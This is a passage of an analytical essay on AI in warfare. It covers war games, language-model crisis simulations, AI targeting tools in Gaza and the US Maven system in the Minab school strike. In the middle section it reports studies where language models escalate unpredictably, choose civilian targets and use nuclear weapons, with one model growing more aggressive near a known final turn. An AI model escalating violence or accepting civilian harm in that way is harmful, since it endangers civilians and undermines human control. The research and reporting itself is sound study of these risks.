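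Governments can also choose not to respond. About two weeks after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Iran had many other reasons to accept, but an accident need not lead to escalation as long as leaders still decide how to respond. Scharre's scenario can happen only if they have given up that decision in advance, at least for some kinds of retaliation. A state can also build a circuit breaker into its own weapons without other states' agreement, for example by limiting how many shots they may fire before a person has to renew permission. However, the market analogy understates the danger in one respect, because the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades of 6 May, but nobody can reverse a strike.

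### A war game about speed

Since no flash war has happened, researchers have relied on games. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had people play out a confrontation in East Asia between China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, in a future where both sides used AI and autonomous systems widely. Players chose how much autonomy to give their forces and used that choice to signal resolve, so handing a system over to automatic control became a kind of threat. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also warned that machines may be worse than people at recognising when an opponent is trying to de-escalate.

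RAND's findings come from a single game, so they can't show how likely such escalation is. The autonomous forces existed only in the game, and their behaviour depended on its designers' assumptions. The players' conduct is better evidence. It suggests a motive for removing the human that is separate from the need to shoot first, since a threat is more credible if the person who made it can no longer easily call it off.

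### Crisis simulations with language models

In 2024, researchers began to use language models as players in war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even when the scenario began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

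That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had language models simulate such teams. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices, which is evidence against using a model to rehearse a particular opponent's reactions.

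In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose targets in 90 crisis simulations set in three regions of the world. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice of supplier could matter as much as many of its procedures. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, with Drinkall's measure of simulated casualties rising from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

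In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with 329 turns in all. In each turn a model could announce one thing and do another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered or fully gave way, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, but in games with a known last turn it became much more aggressive as that turn approached.

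War games are often criticised because players may act differently when the stakes are real. This is a serious problem with human players, who know that their decisions in a game will kill no one. It applies less directly to models. A model advising a real commander would receive a description of the crisis in words, much as it does in a game, and would be no closer to the deaths. But a model may recognise an exercise and answer in the style of the strategy games and thrillers in its training data. Including nuclear strikes in the list of options also encourages models to choose them. Armies would also give models different instructions and further training, and Drinkall says that his results do not predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The simulations are better evidence that models differ from one another, and that developers can change how they behave, than of how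 often any of them would start a war.

These simulations are also poor evidence for a flash war. In all of them the models took turns, each representing a day in some simulations, and nothing depended on answering quickly. Payne's deadline was a last turn, not a time limit for the reply. The models escalated through the actions they chose, whereas in the RAND game machines reacted too fast under settings that people had chosen. A pause would help in the RAND case because the players had not wanted the escalation and could have called it off. When a model recommends escalation, a pause helps only if the officer uses it to form her own view, and laboratory rates of automation bias suggest that many people would not. None of these studies separated the two effects. Researchers could do so by running the same crisis with the same models, varying how long people have before each action takes effect,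 and counting how often they use that time to refuse.

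## Testimony and official statements about AI targeting in Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 is one of the best-documented uses of targeting software in war. Officers formally approved the software's proposals, so the case bears directly on whether such approval amounts to control. But nearly all the evidence is either testimony from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers or statements by the army, and neither comes with the logs needed to determine which account is right.

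### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly proposes places to strike. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, reported that the Gospel's algorithms analyze intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, based on 2023 interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, reports that the Gospel also recommends attacks on the homes of suspected members of Hamas and of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

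Three people told the Post that Lavender scores how likely each person is to belong to a militant group. The score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed address and phone number. Frequent changes of address may have helped identify militants before the war, but by late 2023 the fighting had driven some 1.7 million people in Gaza from their homes, so moving no longer set a militant apart. It is unknown whether anyone adjusted the scores for this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

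Both are decision-support systems with a human in the loop. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a proposed target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must still sign off on every recommendation.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that Israel has also likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet. The dispute is partly about wording, since a database can contain scores, and both sides agree that a listed name still needs confirming. But the IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict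 whether someone is an operative contradicts what three people told the Post.

### From intercepted calls to a strike

Much of the raw data comes from Unit 8200, whose reservists had protested in 2014 against its surveillance of Palestinians. The unit collects private messages, emails and call logs, and it built a shared database, "the pool", with the Mossad, Israel's spy agency. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) used internal company data to measure how much the military relied on American firms. The military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than in the week before the October 7 attack, and by July the data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes. These figures do not separate targeting from other uses.

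In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that officers had used them to identify bombing targets. Microsoft opened an inquiry and in September cut the unit off from some storage and AI services, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had found support for parts of the report, but it had examined its own business records, not its customer's data, so it did not confirm that the calls had led to strikes. The Guardian's sources exposed the storage nearly two years into the war, which fits the earlier point that a few people can expose an operation they could not stop by refusing.

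Software that processed spoken and written Arabic also made errors. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the system could not tell which meaning was intended. An internal audit found that some programs misinterpreted key slang. The unit had meanwhile cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom their superiors considered resistant to AI, according to three people, though these were some of the people best placed to notice such mistakes.

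To strike a person with a high score, the IDF must also locate him. A soldier told the Post that the IDF obtained live photographs of people in their homes, by a method he would not describe, and matched their faces with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the men were still active members, which a photograph cannot establish. Gizmodo describes another program, "Where's Daddy?", which was built, according to +972 Magazine, to strike men in their family homes.

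Staff then estimated how many civilians a strike would endanger. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, the same soldier's unit estimated the number of people present from the phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided it by the district's usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the building showed green and could go to a commander. If the phone count indicated that a fifth of the residents remained, a house that normally held 40 people would count as holding eight, even if all 40 had stayed. The method also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. The soldier thought calling people to ask whether they were at home would have been more accurate, though far slower. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The IDF says it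 uses various methods to make each estimate as accurate as circumstances allow.

### The claims about numbers, errors and civilian deaths

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham that he shared with the Guardian, made the system public in April 2024. Six intelligence officers told him that Lavender had at its peak marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army replied only that these were not confirmed targets and gave no other number. The total also depended on how officers defined a Hamas operative. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* quotes a source who told the Guardian that officers at times used a broader definition, and the system then began to mark civilians. It is not known how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

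According to Ynetnews, the sources said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, found them 90 per cent accurate, and then approved the system for wide use. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 entries would have been wrong. The true number may be higher, because a sample from a strict list is weak evidence about the accuracy of a list that was later broadened. The staff may also have checked the sample against the same intelligence Lavender had used, in which case they could not have found errors in that intelligence. The IDF gave no error rate in its reply, but said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, so on its account a wrong entry should not lead to a strike.

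The claims about permitted civilian deaths matter more for the death toll. The officers said that IDF commanders permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant and more than 100 in an attack on one of the most senior militant commanders. At one point, they said, the limit for junior militants was five. The IDF replied that it assesses every target individually, does not set such limits by category, and never strikes when it expects excessive harm to civilians. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate.

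Later reporting mostly supports the officers. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, told the Post that the army would risk about 15 civilians to kill one low-level member of Hamas. A former legal adviser to the army said that in 2014 the number was one civilian for a high-level target. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk 20 civilians in each strike. Such an order could be compatible with individual assessments if officers assessed each strike and treated 20 as the ceiling, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army set no limits by category.

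### Twenty seconds

In the most widely quoted claim, one officer said that he normally gave each target about 20 seconds before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* repeats a source's statement to the Guardian that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The IDF's answer, that its directives require analysts to conduct an independent examination, does not address what the officer said he did in practice.

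Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, write in a footnote that the account of decisions made in seconds was "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, or Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Post's investigation and say the wider controversy is beyond the scope of their paper.

The Post partly supports them, reporting that vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The 20-second claim is therefore probably wrong as a description of the whole system. But the article also reports that the number of pieces of human intelligence required to validate a Lavender prediction dropped from two to one at the start of the war. One person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was a man, which is the same check that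 the officer said took him 20 seconds. Another said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the predictions. These accounts make the 20-second claim more credible as a description of some approvals in the first weeks.

It does not report what confidence levels commanders accepted. Kahn and colleagues may be right that commanders set the terms, since somebody decided how broadly to define an operative and how much corroboration to demand. The 20-second account could also be true, because if a commander decides that a high score and a male target are enough, meeting that standard takes about 20 seconds.

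The officer's account also suggests that he was not short of time. He told the Guardian that he did dozens of these a day, and even 90 at 20 seconds each would take only half an hour. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers kept the army's target centre running around the clock. If half were on duty at any moment, they worked 3,600 person-hours a day, while Israel struck about 430 targets a day in the first five weeks. That would allow more than eight hours for each target struck, or 50 minutes if vetting took only a tenth of their time. The real figure was lower, because they must also have reviewed many nominated targets that the army never struck, though we don't know how many. Still, the army quite possibly had the capacity to review these cases properly and decided that junior targets did not deserve it. One source defended that decision, saying that nobody wants to invest manpower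 and time in a junior militant during a war.

Kahn and colleagues also argue that what critics blame on the software is often human error, unless an army's own procedures tell operators to follow the software's recommendations without thinking critically. That exception seems to apply to Lavender, because +972 Magazine reported that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not require them to examine why the machine had chosen someone. If that report is accurate, the officers were not careless, and training them about automation bias would have changed very little.

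### Three explanations for the number of strikes

The figures that +972 Magazine collected from the army and other sources show how much faster this campaign was than earlier ones in Gaza.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

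One explanation is that reviewers deferred to the machine and approved targets they would otherwise have rejected. Another is that commanders loosened the rules, making more people and buildings eligible targets and allowing a strike to kill more bystanders. A third is that AI ended a shortage of targets that had previously halted the bombing.

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value in Gaza after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. Aviv Kohavi, the army's former chief of staff, who was promoting his own project, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. But a Unit 8200 commander credited data science with only 450 of the targets the air force struck in 2021, less than a third of the total.

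The timing suggests that AI prolonged the bombing more than it started it. In the first five days of the war Israel struck 2,687 targets, or about 540 a day. Over the next 30 days the average was about 410. According to the Post, the army began with a bank of targets it had compiled over years, and when that ran low it used the Gospel to refill it. Without the software the campaign might have slowed within weeks, as earlier ones did, unless commanders had found other reasons to go on bombing. (Algorithms had probably supplied part of the original bank too, so the division is not clean.)

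The evidence is most direct for the looser rules. Of those first 2,687 targets, 1,329 were what the army calls power targets, such as residential towers and public buildings. Finding a tower block does not require a machine-learning score. Sources who had worked on such strikes in the past said the aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The army maintains that each strike had a legitimate military target. It also stopped routinely firing a small warning shot at a roof before destroying the building.

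Changing the rules also creates targets. A security official who had worked on earlier campaigns said his colleagues did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members. Once commanders allowed it, thousands of houses became possible targets, and software could supply the names and addresses. To strike as many as 30,000 people, an army needs both rules that permit the strikes and a way to find the people. The second and third explanations therefore probably describe two parts of the same change.

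There is less evidence that officers deferred to the machine's judgment. An officer who checks only that the target is male, because his orders require nothing more, may be well aware that the machine makes mistakes. One source did say that he trusted the machine more than he trusted grieving colleagues, since "the machine did it coldly", but the experiments showed that attitudes are a poor guide to how often people follow wrong advice.

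Better reviewers would also have made less difference than the remark about a "stamp of approval" suggests. If 100 attacks targeted supposed junior militants at home and ten of the men were wrongly identified, reviewers who caught every error would stop ten attacks. With 15 civilian deaths permitted per attack, the other 90 could still kill up to 1,350 bystanders without breaking the rule. Many strikes would kill fewer than the maximum, but the example suggests that the limit on civilian deaths mattered more than how accurately targets were identified.

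### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations could be tested against the army's records because they predict different things. If reviewers deferred to Lavender, officers who saw the same files without its score would reject many more of them. If the rules were the cause, the number of permitted deaths should have jumped on the date of a new order, equally for targets found by people and by software, and harm should have dropped when the limit fell to five. If the supply of targets was the cause, strikes should have followed the rate at which the systems produced targets, and fallen whenever the systems were down or had no fresh data.

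An investigator would need the dated orders, the score at which Lavender flagged people each week, the share of nominations that reviewers rejected, and a record of what reviewers opened before deciding. She would also need to know which targets came from software, which the army may not be able to tell her. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's, so the commanders would have been unable to give the algorithm's findings the extra scrutiny they needed. A former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew the difference.

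### The limits of both kinds of testimony

Fortune (2024) pointed out that nobody could verify the claims of +972 Magazine's unnamed sources. Their anonymity is understandable, since Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, but it prevents readers from judging what each source could have seen. An officer may know little about what happened outside his own shift or office. Two of the Post's sources, both former senior commanders, thought the focus on AI was a significant reason the 7 October attack surprised Israel, which may have influenced their view of the software. Different newspapers may also have interviewed some of the same people, in which case the agreement between their reports would count for less. However, several sources described conduct that reflects badly on themselves, which people seldom invent.

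The IDF has an obvious interest in appearing careful, and its account has changed with its audience. In November 2023 it released a video, set to dramatic music, that credited the Gospel with helping it bomb 12,000 targets. Five months later, when journalists asked about Lavender, it described a database and tools for analysts. Its June statement (IDF, 2024) likewise presents its systems as ordinary big-data processing of the kind that militaries use worldwide. These accounts can all be literally true, since they concern different systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. That concession is more credible than the IDF's general assurances because it supports a point made by its critics.

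No court has decided which account is right. A United Nations special committee criticised Israel in November 2024 for AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight, but Israel does not cooperate with the committee, which had no access to the army's records. That month the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant, and its public summary of the charges does not mention AI. In South Africa's genocide case, the International Court of Justice could examine how far software determined what Israel bombed, but it has so far ordered only interim measures. The IDF says that it investigates exceptional incidents itself, but a strike that killed 15 people under a rule permitting 20 might not have counted as exceptional.

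## Maven from Somalia to the Iran war

The United States used similar software, the Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first morning, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. As in Gaza, software helped to pick the targets and people approved them, but this time military investigators examined how one mistaken target was approved. The Pentagon has not published their findings, so the public knows about the internal review only through officials who described it to reporters, mostly anonymously. Their account still gives more detail about what the reviewers of one target knew than anything available on Gaza.

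### Maven's functions and the people who approve its targets

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, and the data company Palantir took over, as Democracy Now! recounts. The programme continued with a different contractor despite the protest, much as the Chinese army replaced the general who refused to go to Tiananmen Square.

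The programme has two main parts, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. The first is computer vision. Developers train algorithms on large amounts of drone video and other imagery, and the military applies them to live feeds to detect people, vehicles and other objects. The second is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for bringing the feeds together on one screen. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the programme, described the system to Democracy Now! as a "Google Earth for war", a map whose white dots each have an elevation, coordinates and a label of friend or foe. Much like the pilot in Sparrow's cockpit, an officer who uses such a map makes the decision but relies on the icon.

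Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the military used Maven in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons to attack them. The system incorporated Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude may have done little more than rank places already in American files. The building in Minab was already in those files, so no algorithm was needed to find it.

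Maven is a decision-support system, and several people stand between its output and a strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* lists intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare targets for attack), legal advisers and commanders. American doctrine also offers an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Separate civilian-harm teams map where civilians live and work, assess whether any are present, and propose ways to attack that endanger them less. The main question in the Minab case is how many of these people looked at anything other than the same old record.

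### Twenty people and a thousand targets

The best-known figure about Maven is a staffing comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the army's 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the output of one that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. With 20 people working at once, that allows 72 seconds of one person's attention per decision.

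The comparison rests largely on the corps' own assessment of its exercises. Much of what the other 1,980 people did in 2003 was probably copying, plotting and passing on information, which software does better, but some of it may have been checking. Nobody has published how many wrong targets either cell approved, so the figure is good evidence that Maven saves labour but does not show whether 20 people catch as many errors as 2,000.

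American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about twice Israel's daily rate in the first five days in Gaza. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing in the reporting on the strike on the school in Minab contradicts him. People approved the strike, and The New Indian Express notes that no available evidence shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school. But Cooper was describing formal accountability. Whether his staff also had effective control depends on what they could find out about each target in the time they had.

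Staff had longer than the strike rate suggests, because most of the work came before the first missile. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, after diplomatic negotiations collapsed. In earlier conflicts, preparing lists of proposed targets could take staff hours, including judging whether each target suited the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of that work took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. That figure describes the preparation of target lists and does not show how long anybody spent examining the building in Minab.

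### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, the Iranians fenced the school off from the base between 2013 and 2016, painted it in bright colours and added playgrounds. Commercial satellite images showed the new walls and separate entrances by about 2017, and a football field and children's markings a year later. The school was still within the same outer compound as the base, according to an Associated Press assessment published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some pupils were children of officers who worked at the base, and others came from the town.

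In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded some of these changes, but the digital tool the analyst used wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both systems, still classified the school as a legitimate military target.

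In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to settle the list of targets, according to officials cited by Hindustan Times. The site's old classification went into Maven with everything else, and Maven helped staff set priorities. The site then went through the human reviews, and officials said confidence that it was military remained high at each stage. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the old classification.

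Target vetting and a review by the civilian-harm team might also have helped. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone at Centcom did it. Centcom had cut the civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site.

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Some people in the Pentagon reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible, although the administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

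The New York Times reported that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But imagery of that age in February 2026 would date from about 2019, when the school's walls, entrances and football field were already visible from above. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it did show the changes and the reviewers did not recognise them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* favours the second explanation, saying that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite imagery. Newer imagery would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

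### Old data, staff cuts, reliance on Maven and the ordered pace

The officials described a series of preventable lapses. These differed in importance and in who could have corrected them. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the officials' account.

| Failure | Who could have corrected it | Would correcting it alone have saved the school? |
|---|---|---|
| Old classification in the database | Intelligence agencies, from 2019 at the latest | Very probably |
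| Civilian-harm team reduced and not consulted | Pentagon leaders and Centcom | Quite possibly |
| Reliance on Maven to flag old data | Centcom and Palantir | Only if staff had then checked in some other way |
| Shortened preparation | The administration and senior commanders | Doubtful, unless staff had consulted new sources |

The database error came first and had nothing to do with AI. If someone had copied the analyst's note into the right system, the site would probably never have reached Maven. Each of the other failures removed a chance to catch the error.

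The cuts to the civilian-harm team may have mattered less than the fact that a target could go forward without its review. If the staff had five days to prepare 1,000 targets, and the team worked 12 hours a day on nothing else, ten people would have had 36 minutes for each target, and one person would have had less than four. Thirty-six minutes is plenty of time to find a school that operated openly, and even four might have been enough, since Reuters later found this one by scanning Iranian business listings. The cuts still did damage, because a commander is less likely to wait for a team of one, and one person cannot look closely at every doubtful case. But restoring the ten posts would not help much if the team's approval remained optional.

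The reliance on Maven was an omission error, but it differs from the laboratory version, in which Skitka's students had an aid that was supposed to announce every event. Hindustan Times reports that Palantir denies it was responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. If Palantir is right, Centcom's staff were relying on a function that nobody had promised them. People familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for data quality, but that users of such systems can come to expect things the contract does not include.

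Palantir's defence may be correct as a matter of contract. It also follows the pattern that Elish found in the certification of autopilots. If the makers never undertook to detect bad intelligence, missing it doesn't count as a failure of the product. The failure is then attributed to the staff, who had a screen that drew on more than 150 sources and a few days to get through the list. Both sides have a motive for their account, since Palantir wants to sell software and officials under investigation may prefer to say that they trusted it too much than that they didn't look. The contract and Centcom's instructions to its staff would show what the staff were entitled to expect of the software, but neither appears to be public.

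After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for facts that would rule it out and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already flagged some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious. Palantir could apparently build such a check within months, so someone could have asked for it before the war. But a check limited to the official database would not have caught the error, because the school was consistently listed there as a military site. It would have needed access to the other tool, which contained the analyst's note, or to a recent image or a public map.

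The tempo was at least partly a choice. The United States and Israel decided when to start the war, and the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. Commanders, aircraft and missile launchers are easiest to hit before they disperse, and destroying them early may save the attacker's own forces. These reasons apply much less to a building that had stood on the same spot for over a decade and would still have been there on the third day. Planners could have first struck whatever would move or shoot back, and held the other fixed sites until somebody had checked them against a second source. Maven did not set the pace, but it made a fast campaign easier to order, because staff could hardly have prepared so many targets in a few days without it.

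More time might not have saved the school. The wrong classification went uncorrected for about seven years after the analyst's note, and for most of that time nobody was in a hurry. If the reviewers had spent extra days re-reading the same record, they would have become more confident but no better informed. This counts against the simplest argument about supervisors, which is that the machine is too fast for them. The people who approved this target mainly lacked independent information, and lack of time was one of several reasons they did not get it.

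In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the arrangement failed to track the most important fact, because it would have produced the same decision whether the building held sailors or six-year-olds. It did better on tracing, since investigators can connect the deaths to people who left the databases unconnected, reduced the civilian-harm team and shortened the preparation. Most of these people had more freedom to act than the officer who gave the final approval.

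### Recklessness and the unpublished report

In September 2026 a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission's experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door. The experts had written to Washington three times and received no reply (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The White House dismissed the report and the council that commissioned it.

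The mission's account differs from the officials' in two ways, the first of which is what the Americans thought they were attacking. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. The officials spoke of an old label on a building. Both could be true, because a report of a commander's presence is more believable if the database lists the place as military. But if there was such a report, somebody had a recent reason to look at this building, and the failure to notice a playground is harder to excuse. The report would also weaken the case for waiting, since a commander can leave.

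The second difference concerns state of mind. The mission held that the failure went beyond negligence, because the United States attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". According to the officials, confidence in the target stayed high throughout. A reviewer who is sincerely confident about a building is not aware of a substantial risk that it is a school. But her superiors may have known that the database was old, that auditors had criticised it, and that a list of 1,000 sites drawn from it in a few days would contain mistakes, even if they didn't know which entries were wrong. The commander in the reply to Matthias is in the same position, and blaming him for it seems fair, but it is less certain that such knowledge would be enough for a criminal court. The mission's wording moves towards knowledge and risk, as Bo expected the law to do, but its report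 is not binding.

The Pentagon's own report could settle some of this. In March, a preliminary inquiry pointed to American responsibility, and a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer said an intelligence error was the probable cause. Cooper conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, officials said the full investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said it was still going on. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff they intended to hold the report until after the November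 midterm elections at the earliest. No release had been reported by early December.

A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, so it could avoid the deadline by keeping this one open. A draft Senate bill also seeks to compel the report's release.

In the meantime, leaks have made some of the report's findings public. Bloomberg relied on more than two dozen current and former officials. Under the odds assumed in the earlier example, someone in a cell of 20 goes to the press about one time in ten, so not every small targeting cell can be relied on to produce its own witnesses. In this case, a formal inquiry had assembled the evidence, and many people besides the targeting staff knew its findings. They exposed the mistake about seven months after the children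 died.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes mistakes more or less common. The closest to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where American forces had carried out raids and drone strikes for over a decade, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. According to Manson's book, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Maven's algorithms had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) presents the figures that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026.

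| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths slightly more than tripled, but most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more frequent strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The rise in the toll per strike, about a third, is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With so few strikes, the difference between one in seven and one in five could easily arise by chance.

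It would also be wrong to attribute either part of the increase to Maven, because the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that it would not harm civilians. Looser rules would be expected to lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike with or without an algorithm, as they probably did in Gaza. The last eight or nine months of the period before Maven already fell under the new rules. Comparing those months with the two years that followed would be fairer, but with so few months, chance would be an even greater problem.

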